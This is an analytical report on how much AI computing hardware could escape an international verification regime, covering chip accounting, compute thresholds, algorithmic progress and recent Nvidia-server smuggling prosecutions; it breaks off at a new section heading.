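# Estimating hidden AI compute under imperfect verification

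## What counts as hidden compute and how it is measured

Hidden AI compute is AI computing power that someone could use in violation of an international agreement without the other parties knowing. The subject grew out of proposals to limit frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Most of these proposals cap the computation used to build a system, and such a cap does little unless the parties can find the hardware. They would look for it through a verification regime, which consists of the declarations, inspections, monitoring and intelligence work they use to check on one another. Declared compute consists of chips whose owner, location and number are on record with the regime. Hidden compute can be chips missing from that record, or unreported time on recorded chips.

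No verification regime would find all hidden compute, so anyone designing an agreement needs to estimate how much would go undetected and whether that amount is enough to do harm.

### Why agreements count chips

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the many parallel calculations that AI models require. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and draws about as much electricity as a microwave oven, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a primer from the research organisation Epoch AI. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centres, which are buildings with the power supply and cooling to run them.

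Training a model means passing large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, at each step. Analysts measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and developers achieve perhaps 40% of that in a large run. At that rate, one H100 would need about 1,700 years to train GPT-4. OpenAI used about 20,000 chips of an older type for 90 to 100 days.

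Those chips have to work as one machine. By Patel and Nishball's figures, the weights and working data of a model that size can fill 10.8 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so it takes 135 chips just to store one copy. Developers split each layer of the model among the chips in a server, spread the layers over many servers, and feed different data to different groups of servers. The chips constantly exchange results, so they generally sit on one campus with very fast links between them.

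Compute is the easiest part of AI development to police. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that verifiable controls are easier to apply to chips than to data and algorithms because chips are physical. The supply chain is also narrow, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would rather limit what a system can do than how much computation went into it. They use the number of operations as a proxy because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

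### Four routes out of sight

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks: finding existing chips, tracking new ones, and making sure monitored sites obey the rules. Each task can fail, which gives three routes to hidden compute. Rented computing time should be counted separately as a fourth route.

*Undeclared stock* is hardware that existed before the agreement and that its owner did not declare. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that states that expect an agreement may stockpile chips beforehand, and may refuse to allow any count of the hardware in their military data centres. If the regime tracks all new production, the undeclared stock stops growing once the agreement takes effect.

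*Diversion* moves chips from a lawful or declared buyer to a forbidden user or place. It can continue as long as factories keep producing chips. Smuggled chips often lack the sales and financial records that investigators would otherwise follow.

In *forbidden work on declared clusters*, inspectors know the building and have counted the chips, but the operator runs something other than what it reported. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate this case from hidden data centres and scattered collections of chips because it calls for different tools. The missing quantity is chip-time rather than chips. A cluster of 100,000 chips that spends a tenth of its hours on secret work does as much secret computation as 10,000 hidden chips running continuously.

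*Rented cloud time* also runs on chips whose location may be known. Here, though, the owner may be honest while the customer hides who it is or what it is doing. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would still let non-member countries rent chips in member countries under monitoring, with the option of banning such rentals later.

The routes can overlap. A diverted chip may end up in a data centre that sells time to a disguised customer, and an estimate should count it once, under the route that first hid it from the regime.

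### The basic estimate

For each route the calculation has three factors, and the total is the sum over the four routes:

**hidden compute at a given date = chips that leave × chance that they are still unfound at that date × share usable for large-scale work**

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that two years into an agreement, a country has kept back computing capacity equal to 200,000 H100s, with a 30% chance that it is still unfound and 80% of it usable. That contributes 48,000 H100-equivalents (200,000 × 0.3 × 0.8) to the expected total. Diverted capacity of 100,000, with a 60% chance of staying unfound and 50% of it usable, adds 30,000. Secret work on declared clusters equal to 20,000 chips running full time, with a 50% chance of escaping notice and all of it usable, adds 10,000. Rented time equal to another 20,000 chips, with a 50% chance of escaping notice and 20%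 of it usable, adds 2,000. The expected total is 90,000 H100-equivalents.

That figure is an average over possible outcomes, and it can mislead because inspectors either find a site or miss it. If all 100,000 diverted chips sit in one building with a 60% chance of escaping notice, the number still hidden will be either 100,000 or zero. If they are spread evenly across a hundred buildings, each with an independent 60% chance of escaping notice, the number will almost certainly be close to 60,000. The average is the same in both cases but the danger is different, so an estimate should include a range as well as a mean.

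The usable share is the least certain of the three factors. Loose chips need servers, power, cooling and networking before they can train large models. Breakdowns also reduce the usable share. Patel and Nishball calculate that in a new cluster of 100,000 chips, with network links that each last five years on average, the first link failure would stop the job after about 26 minutes. A buyer of smuggled chips without spare parts or the manufacturer's engineers would presumably lose more time to breakdowns than a commercial laboratory.

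The main reason for setting the usable share low used to be that hidden chips would be dispersed, but that reason is weaker now. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe twenty sites of 5,000 H100s pooling their work in one training run. They suggest that even a 30% cost penalty for splitting the work would not deter a state. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that such distributed training loses almost nothing. The usable share also depends on whether the chips are for training a model or running one. Barnett notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a single cluster of a few. Once a dangerous model exists and its weights have leaked, small, scattered groups of chips that are useless for training can be used to run it.

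A count of smuggled chips therefore supplies only one factor in an estimate of hidden compute, and only for one route. It does not show how many of those chips would stay hidden under inspections far stricter than today's export enforcement, or how many could be used together. It also measures breaches of export controls rather than of an agreement to declare chips. Smuggled chips are hidden from the exporting country's customs officers, but the receiving government may know exactly where they are and could declare them when it joins an agreement. The count also omits chips that a state bought legally and then did not declare.

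### H100-equivalents and electricity

Chips differ greatly in power, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100. Google's TPUv7 has a ratio of about 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Scher and colleagues instead use the H100's 16-bit rate of 989 trillion operations per second, which gives much the same ratio for most chips. Both methods rely on specification-sheet figures that leave out memory and networking, which can matter as much in practice.

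Sources switch between chips and H100e, sometimes within one argument, so their figures are not always directly comparable. Koopmanschap and Barten count world production in chips (about 20 million by late 2025) and the size of hidden facilities in H100e. A million unaccounted-for chips could be well over a million H100e if they are recent models, or well under if they are old ones.

A cluster's electricity use can be estimated from its hardware. Patel and Nishball give 700 watts for the H100 itself, about 575 for its share of the rest of the server, and roughly 10% more for storage and switches. The total is about 1,400 watts per chip, or 140 megawatts (MW) for 100,000 chips, which they round up to 150 MW. The servers alone use nearly 130 MW, so 130 to 150 MW is a fair range.

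The range applies only to actual H100s. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW data centre at Meta with 83,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, which deliver twice the H100's performance per watt. At that ratio, the site matches about 200,000 H100s, and 100,000 H100e of GB200s would need only about 75 MW. An inspector who finds 75 MW of unexplained demand could therefore have found either 50,000 or 100,000 H100e, depending on the chip generation.

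A cluster of 100,000 H100s performs about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, assuming 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip and 40% utilisation. On the same assumptions, 1,000 H100s perform 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days. Lower-precision arithmetic is faster, and Patel and Nishball calculate that the larger cluster would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days with 8-bit numbers.

The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard. A hidden 100,000 H100e would be one-fifteenth of that.

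### How much hidden compute matters

Whether a fifteenth is a lot depends on the compute threshold, the amount of computation above which an agreement's rules apply. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the published proposals and found that their strict limits, above which training is forbidden, differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10²⁴ operations, a little below what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took to train. Al Ramiah and colleagues chose 10²⁵. Miotti and colleagues, and separately Aguirre, chose 10²⁷, nearly fifty times what GPT-4 took to train.

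The table shows how many H100s would reach each limit, at 40% utilisation and 1,400 watts per chip.

| Strict threshold (operations) | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days | Power for the 100-day run | H100s needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 MW | 80 |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 MW | 800 |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 MW | 79,000 |

A hidden stock of 50,000 usable H100s would cross the lowest limit in about 14 hours, the middle one in six days, and the highest in 19 months. The same stock would therefore be disastrous for an agreement that set the lowest limit but tolerable for one that set the highest. The power column also matters because satellite methods for spotting data centres become unreliable below roughly 10 MW.

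A low threshold also makes the percentage of chips located a poor guide to risk. A regime that had located 99.9% of 20 million chips would still have missed 20,000. If those were working H100s, they could complete about 70 runs of 10²⁴ operations every 100 days. Scher and colleagues argue more generally that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world's total.

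Several proposals also limit speed or cluster size, to make secret training too slow to be worth attempting. Miotti and colleagues would forbid clusters above 10¹⁹ operations per second, about 10,000 H100s at peak, and Aguirre would forbid those above 10²⁰. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents. They reason that 16 H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations, where their draft requires approval, and two years to reach 10²⁴, which it forbids. The draft also bans joining many such clusters together to evade the threshold.

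### Better algorithms shrink the amount that matters

Over time, developers learn to reach the same level of ability with less computation. A compute threshold that ruled out dangerous models when the parties signed would allow them a few years later, and a hidden stock of compute that had been too small to produce such models would become large enough.

Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold gain each year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold, and he thinks the true figure is 80% likely to lie between twofold and fiftyfold. The highest of these estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the group behind the 10²⁴ proposal. It tracked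 the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute, and found that the compute required halved about every two months.

The amount of hidden compute needed for a dangerous ability depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. Suppose the ability takes 10²⁷ operations on the day an agreement starts, or 290,000 H100s running for 100 days. The requirement has to fall a hundredfold before 2,900 H100s can do it in the same time. That takes more than six years at a twofold annual efficiency gain, about four years at threefold, two years at tenfold, and a little over 13 months at sixtyfold.

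There is a decent argument that small hidden clusters would not get the full benefit of better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. If that is right, part of the apparent steady progress in algorithms came from larger runs, and an agreement that stopped runs from growing would slow that progress too. Ho takes the finding seriously but does not consider it conclusive, because the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations and the paper extrapolates to 10²³. He also suspects that better training data explains much of the improvement. One way to get such data is distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of its training computation. A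 covert team with access to strong existing models could use this method without a large cluster.

For this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict both chips and research on algorithms. Their draft also lets the head of the agreement's technical body lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it.

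## Counting chips against production and ownership records

The simplest check on undeclared stock and diversion is arithmetic. Factories made a certain number of chips, and any that inspectors cannot match to a data centre, an export record or a scrapyard are missing. The chip balance puts this as a subtraction:

**chips unaccounted for = chips produced − chips located, exported or scrapped**

For a single country, imports count as production. Subtracting the chips in ownership records from production leaves a remainder that includes any hidden chips, but also chips that honest owners forgot to report, chips waiting in warehouses, and chips that never existed because somebody overestimated production.

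### From the factory to the scrapyard

The balance starts with production, which is relatively easy to verify because so few companies can make AI chips. TSMC has a near-monopoly on fabrication and, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these companies could compare their records. If a factory under-reported its output, for example, it would seem to have bought too much memory. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a regime could track every new chip from fabrication to installation, and could halt production if tracking failed. They think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would be so large and complex.

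No public register of this kind exists, so Epoch AI estimates production from company accounts. It takes Nvidia's revenue from AI hardware, splits it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divides by an estimated price for each model. This method can be checked against figures that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave in late 2025. He said Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. These estimates are close for market research, but the Blackwell gap of 460,000 chips, at about 2.5 H100e each, amounts to more than a million H100e. The error was larger for Amazon's Trainium2 chip. Epoch AI first estimated 2.5 million of them, partly from satellite images of two large sites, and Amazon then disclosed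 that the number was 1.4 million.

Sales records are weaker evidence than factory counts because Nvidia often sells first to server assemblers, such as Dell or Supermicro, and only estimates which end customer will receive the hardware. To estimate who owns the chips, Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's statements that the biggest cloud companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that half using analysts' estimates, then adjusts the shares to fit each company's spending on equipment. For 2025 this gives Microsoft about 21% of the revenue, Meta 13%, and Amazon and Google 9% each. The method does not use serial numbers, so the chips attributed to each company are inferred from its estimated share of Nvidia's revenue.

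Finding the chips is harder still, because they go from a handful of factories to a very large number of buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 0.1 MW, enough for roughly a hundred H100s. An owner can move chips between data centres without a sale.

Scrap records are probably the weakest part of the count. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, arguing that recent sales far exceed older ones. That is reasonable for tracking growth but not for verification, since a state could report working chips as scrap. Suppose owners of 20 million chips report scrapping a tenth of them each year. If one in twenty of those chips still works, 100,000 working chips disappear from the records annually, unless inspectors insist on seeing the remains.

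### What the public figures cover

Koopmanschap and Barten take their world figures from Epoch AI. The total is 20.2 million "frontier AI chips". Of these, 15.7 million have a known corporate owner, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers, and 3.36 million belong to other owners, some of them unknown. About 15% of the total is in large facilities that Epoch AI has identified.

The unit is wrong, though. Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million is the number of H100-equivalents (H100e) sold through 2025, not the number of physical chips. The error barely changes the total because the two counts happen to be close. Epoch AI's quarterly sales table from January 2026, which was missing part of the last quarter and still had the old Trainium2 figure, adds up to 20.7 million physical chips and 18 million H100e. Blackwells, which each count as more than one H100e, roughly offset millions of weaker chips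 from Google, Amazon and others.

The unit matters more for the remainder. A missing million H100e might be 400,000 of Nvidia's B200s. It could not consist entirely of H20s, the cut-down model Nvidia designed for China, because Nvidia sold about 1.5 million of those, which amount to only 224,000 H100e.

| Category | Million H100e | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Sold worldwide through 2025 | 20.2 | 100% |
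| Attributed to a named company | 15.7 | 78% |
| Attributed to Chinese customers as a group | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other owners, known and unknown | 3.36 | 17% |
| Operating in identified large sites, March 2026 | 5.2 | 26% |

The last row overlaps with the ones above it. It is also newer than the 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten report.

Seven American companies hold practically all of the 15.7 million H100e with known owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, which works out to 14.3 million H100e. The cloud company CoreWeave had about 850,000 and Elon Musk's xAI about 550,000. In practice, then, a known owner is a large American company that publishes accounts or talks about its data centres.

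All these totals are nearly a year old. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, sales in 2026 will exceed those of all previous years combined.

### An owner is not a location

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the database behind the ownership figures, records which companies own chips and does not try to establish where the chips are. It assigns chips to companies informally, without legal or financial criteria, and lists rented chips under the cloud company that owns them. For example, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has access to about 1.7 million H100e but owns almost none of it, so the database lists those chips under Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. An American company's chips may be abroad, since the big cloud companies often build in other countries.

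Even a correct purchase record can mislead about who holds the chips. Journalists have alleged that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia. An ownership table would list all the ordered chips as Megaspeed's.

Far fewer chips have a known location. The sites that Epoch AI had identified by 31 March 2026 held 5.2 million H100e. The other 74% is not deliberately concealed. The project looks for the largest sites, and much of the rest is presumably in ordinary commercial data centres that nobody has tried to list, or still waiting for installation. Epoch AI doubts that many sites are larger than the ones it has found, but it concentrates on the United States and says it may have missed a large facility elsewhere. It lists only one site in mainland China, Alibaba's Zhangbei campus, which had about 130,000 H100e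 in January 2026, or about 12% of the compute that the ownership figures attribute to Chinese customers.

### Does the remainder limit the largest hidden cluster?

Koopmanschap and Barten use the ownership figures to cap the size of a hidden cluster, since it cannot contain more chips than are unaccounted for. They set aside the 15.7 million, expect much of the other 4.5 million to be traceable too, and conclude that roughly a million chips are unaccounted for. They do not show how they get from 4.5 million to one million.

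This works only if the owners' records correctly show where the 15.7 million H100e are. Any of the seven American companies seems unlikely to divert chips secretly on its own while shareholders and lenders are watching. But the threat to an agreement is a covert project, meaning a secret programme run by a state that has signed it, and a government could order a company to set chips aside and keep quiet. One per cent of the 15.7 million is 157,000 H100e, enough for a cluster more than one and a half times the size of the usual example of 100,000 H100e.

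The limit also assumes that the production total is right. If a secret factory exists or the estimate is too low, the extra chips are left out of the subtraction. Large-scale secret production is hard to believe at present, but an underestimate is plausible, since the Blackwell discrepancy alone would account for the whole million.

For China, the argument fails for a different reason. Koopmanschap and Barten count the 1.12 million H100e attributed to Chinese customers as probably traceable, but knowing that a chip is Chinese-owned does not rule out China hiding it. The figure also appears to leave out smuggled chips, since Nvidia's legal sales to China (about 400,000 H100e) and Huawei's output (about 700,000) account for nearly all of it. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) brings the Chinese stock to about 1.8 million. ChinaTalk's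 *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million, partly because it includes foreign chips that Chinese companies rent through the cloud. Until inspectors have counted some of the chips inside China, the upper limit on what the state could hide there is the whole domestic stock.

In other respects a million is far too high. The "other" category belongs to dozens of small cloud companies, to state-backed projects in countries such as Canada, France and Singapore, and to firms such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e in September 2025. No single actor could collect all of that in one place. A site with a million H100e would also have been larger than Meta's Prometheus, which had 760,000 and was the largest site Epoch AI knew to be operating in May 2026. So a million is neither a safe upper limit nor a sensible best guess. Koopmanschap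 and Barten's conclusion, which they base on the limits of detection methods, is better supported. They conclude that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

### Chinese production

The narrow supply chain is much less helpful for counting chips that China makes for itself, of which Huawei's Ascend series is the main example. Huawei does not publish revenue figures like those used to check Nvidia's chip counts, so Epoch AI combines estimates from outside analysts, and these disagree. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Ascend chips, most of them the newer 910C. The brokerage Bernstein expected 700,000, split evenly between the 910C and the older 910B. The US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000, although it may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain.

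The highest and lowest of these estimates differ by roughly 400,000 H100e of computing power, enough for four clusters of 100,000 H100e each. Epoch AI uses figures near the top of the range. It gives intervals for its figures but calls the intervals "relatively unprincipled" and advises readers not to take them too literally. It also assumes that Huawei sold everything it made, which may be wrong, and attributes all the sales to Chinese customers without identifying them.

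A verification regime could narrow this gap quickly if China admitted inspectors to its chip factories. Without them, the number of chips China produces is as uncertain as the number it owns, and better records of foreign sales would not help.

### The comparison with nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have kept balances of this kind for decades. At a plant that handles plutonium in bulk, the operator calculates how much should be present by adding receipts to the opening stock and subtracting shipments, then measures how much is present. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". Some plutonium is always dissolved in acid, stuck in pipes or mixed into waste, so each measurement has an error and the difference is rarely zero, even when none has been diverted.

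At a large reprocessing plant, the measurement error can exceed the amount of plutonium needed for a weapon. Japan's plant at Rokkasho is designed to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1% error, which is typical for such plants, comes to 80 kg a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg as enough for a bomb, so enough plutonium for ten bombs could be missing without being distinguishable from ordinary measurement error.

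Inspectors can count chips exactly, as they can sealed fuel assemblies but not dissolved plutonium. If a register lists 100,000 chips at a site and inspectors find 99,990, the gap reflects ten missing chips, not measurement error. Errors in a chip balance come from the records, which may omit chips, count them twice, falsely report them as scrapped, or list servers whose processors have been removed. Better measurement does little to reduce these errors, but comparing records kept by different parties can do more. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this mismatch consistent with smuggling.

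In a stock of 20 million chips, a 5% error in the records is a million chips, so the balance could not distinguish ten hidden clusters of 100,000 from none. In April 2026 Epoch AI found an error of this size in its own data. It had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category, which covers chips with no named owner, and this had inflated both the category and the world total by about a million H100e, or around 5%. Epoch AI's published list of data centres also contains an entry called "TEST for cooling quantities", with the same figures as Google's site in Omaha, up to 140,000 H100e.

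These are slips by a small research group working from public sources. A regime with access to factories and data centres should do much better, and would need to. Noticing a missing cluster of 100,000 H100e in a stock of 20 million requires a balance accurate to within 0.5%. Under the strictest proposed threshold, where 290 H100s could complete a forbidden training run in 100 days, the tolerance is about one chip in 70,000.

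That kind of accuracy is plausible for chips that a regime registers at the factory. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. They would start with self-reports and physical inspections, then use cameras to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. The same accuracy is less plausible for chips sold before the register opens, because inspectors would have to reconstruct their history from sales records like those above. This older stock grows every quarter that the register is delayed. Shipments of Google's TPUs alone added about 2 million H100e to it in the third quarter of 2026.

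## What smuggling prosecutions and investigations show

Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep its most powerful AI chips out of China through licences, paperwork about end users, checks by sellers and occasional inspections. These controls are the closest thing so far to a real trial of chip verification. The trial is only partial because American officials can question exporters and visit buyers in third countries but have no general right to look for chips inside China. The court cases describe in some detail how smugglers got chips past the checks, but they are much weaker evidence of how many chips got through.

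### The rules since 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. It refuses these licences by default, according to *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a July 2026 briefing from C4ADS, a research organisation that traces illicit trade. The US government extended the licence requirement to Nvidia's cut-down H20 in April 2025 but let some sales resume later that year, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). President Trump has also permitted sales of advanced chips to vetted Chinese customers. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department addressed exports to transit countries. Exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil will need licences unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S.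 Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.

### Four cases

The largest case concerns Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged its co-founder Wally Liaw, the general manager of its Taiwan office, Steven Chang, and an outside broker, Willy Sun. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that the men had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use and then send them on to China. The servers held H200 and B200 chips, according to Fortune (2026).

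The Southeast Asian company spent $2.5 billion, the figure in most headlines, on Supermicro servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors quantify the diversion for only part of that, alleging that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Much of the rest may well have gone there too, since the indictment describes a scheme that ran for about two years, but a careful count should start from $510 million.

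AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang remains at large. Supermicro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men. The case now includes an admission of guilt, but Liaw's alleged role remains unproven.

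Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that the unnamed Southeast Asian company in the case is based in Bangkok and that the Chinese technology group Alibaba was one of several end customers. The indictment charges neither company. If the sources are right, the usable share of these chips could be high, because Alibaba already runs large data centres.

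In a newer case, federal authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian reseller called EarthMade Computer, on 1 October 2026. In the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official says that Lui allegedly sold to the Chinese government itself. According to Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026), prosecutors allege in the indictment that Lui and others sent servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, with false documents about who would use them. They also allege that two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million in the first ten months of 2024.

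In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. The defendants include a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office and two sales managers at Supermicro's. According to the prosecutors, 74 servers reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Customs officers intercepted the other 56, which the exporters had declared for Japan (Stan, 2026, *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*). The prosecutors want five-year sentences for four of the nine, including the Nvidia manager.

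The case against Hao Global, a small company near Houston, is the only one of the four in which the central figure has admitted guilt. The Justice Department announced in December 2025 that the company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. According to court documents, Hsu and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Proceedings against other people accused in the scheme seem to have gone more slowly. Bloomberg's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reports that a Houston judge delayed a chip-smuggling trial, probably theirs, in June 2026. He had earlier ordered the government to hand over White House communications on the decision to let some Chinese customers buy advanced chips, but then withdrew the order.

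### Converting dollars to chips

Outside Taiwan, prosecutors have mostly given the value of the goods rather than the number of chips, so estimating the number requires a price. One Earthmade order was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each, which is about right for a server with eight H100-generation chips. B300 servers sell for around $1 million in China, close to double the American price, according to The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026). That puts the American price at roughly $500,000. The estimates below use these two prices and assume eight chips per server.

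| Case | Alleged or admitted scale | Approximate chips | Period | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion ordered, of which at least $510 million expressly alleged to have gone to China | 8,000–14,500 for the $510 million | October 2023 to December 2025 | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
| Earthmade | Over $300 million | 8,500 | 2023 to 2024 | Owner arrested and charged |
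| Taiwan | 130 servers, of which 74 delivered | 1,040, of which 590 delivered | From February 2025 | Nine people indicted |
| Hao Global | At least $160 million, including attempts | 4,600 | October 2024 to May 2025 | Company and owner pleaded guilty |

The range for Supermicro depends on the mix of chips. If all the servers held H200s, $510 million would buy about 14,500 chips, each counted as one H100e. If they all held B200s, it would buy only about 8,000 chips, but these would provide more computing power, about 20,000 H100e.

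Even the smallest of these cases would matter under a strict agreement. The 74 servers that reached China from Taiwan come to about 1,500 H100e. Together, they could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the lowest of the proposed limits, in about 20 days.

### What the checks missed

Smugglers often needed only false paperwork. EconoTimes reports that in a Los Angeles prosecution, shipments to Malaysia and Singapore had export papers that looked valid because neither destination required a licence at the time. In a Florida case, the supposed buyer was an estate agency that, according to prosecutors, had never completed a property deal.

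The sellers in the Taiwanese case had stricter rules, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). A buyer had to be on Nvidia's approved list and document who would use the servers and for what. For orders of more than eight servers, staff from Nvidia and Supermicro also had to inspect the site. Flying Tiger, which ordered the 130 servers, had got onto the list, and the inspection took place. Prosecutors allege that the Nvidia manager and a Supermicro employee brought unsuspecting colleagues to a real data centre and concealed that Flying Tiger had not leased enough space there. The Nvidia manager then reported the check as complete.

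That data centre also lacked the electricity for the order. Based on the power consumption of similar chips, 130 such servers would need about 2 megawatts, so a visitor who asked how much spare power the building had might have noticed the problem. This would have worked only if the answer was honest, and a project manager at the company that runs the data centre is among those under indictment.

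In the Supermicro case, inspectors allegedly mistook replica servers for real ones. Supermicro's own compliance staff audited the Southeast Asian buyer in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas and that the real servers were already in China. They say Sun helped set up some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department visit in December 2025 and made false statements to the officer who came.

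This is a problem for the chip balance, which relies on inspectors counting chips exactly. The count of 2,107 was exact, but at eight chips per server it would have recorded about 17,000 chips as located, and the balance would have shown none missing. A visual count establishes only how many objects look like servers. To learn how many chips are present, inspectors also have to test that the machines compute, confirm that they are the ones the factory shipped, and return often enough to know that they are still there.

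Even an inspection that misses fraud on the day can force the other side to do things that investigators find later. The alleged deception at Supermicro took thousands of replicas, rented warehouses and several accomplices, each of which increased the risk of exposure. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations for the December visit, and the Justice Department published images from the footage when it announced the charges three months later.

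### How the schemes came to light

Estimating a detection probability from these cases requires knowing how each scheme was discovered, but public accounts give few details. In Taiwan, customs officers stopped the last shipment, and Supermicro says its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrest of its two employees. The Justice Department's announcements about Supermicro and Earthmade leave out what started those investigations. A scheme can collapse because of a tip from a colleague, a suspicious bank transfer or an intercepted message, and these have very different implications, since more inspectors, for example, would not produce more tips.

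The evidence on timing is clearer, but discouraging. The alleged Supermicro scheme ran for about 26 months before the December inspection. The US Department of Justice alleges that the Florida scheme lasted equally long, from September 2023 to November 2025. The last payments that Kovar mentions in the Earthmade case date from October 2024, almost two years before the indictment. Investigators may have known about these schemes long before they brought charges, so detection may have been faster than these dates suggest. Even so, the 14,500 H200s that $510 million could have bought could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in two days. If an agreement set its limit that low, an investigation that succeeded after a year or two would punish the smugglers but come too late to prevent the run.

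These durations probably understate how long smuggling schemes generally last, because they come from schemes that have already ended in charges. A scheme that began in 2023 and is still running has lasted longer than any of them.

### Procurement contracts and trade records

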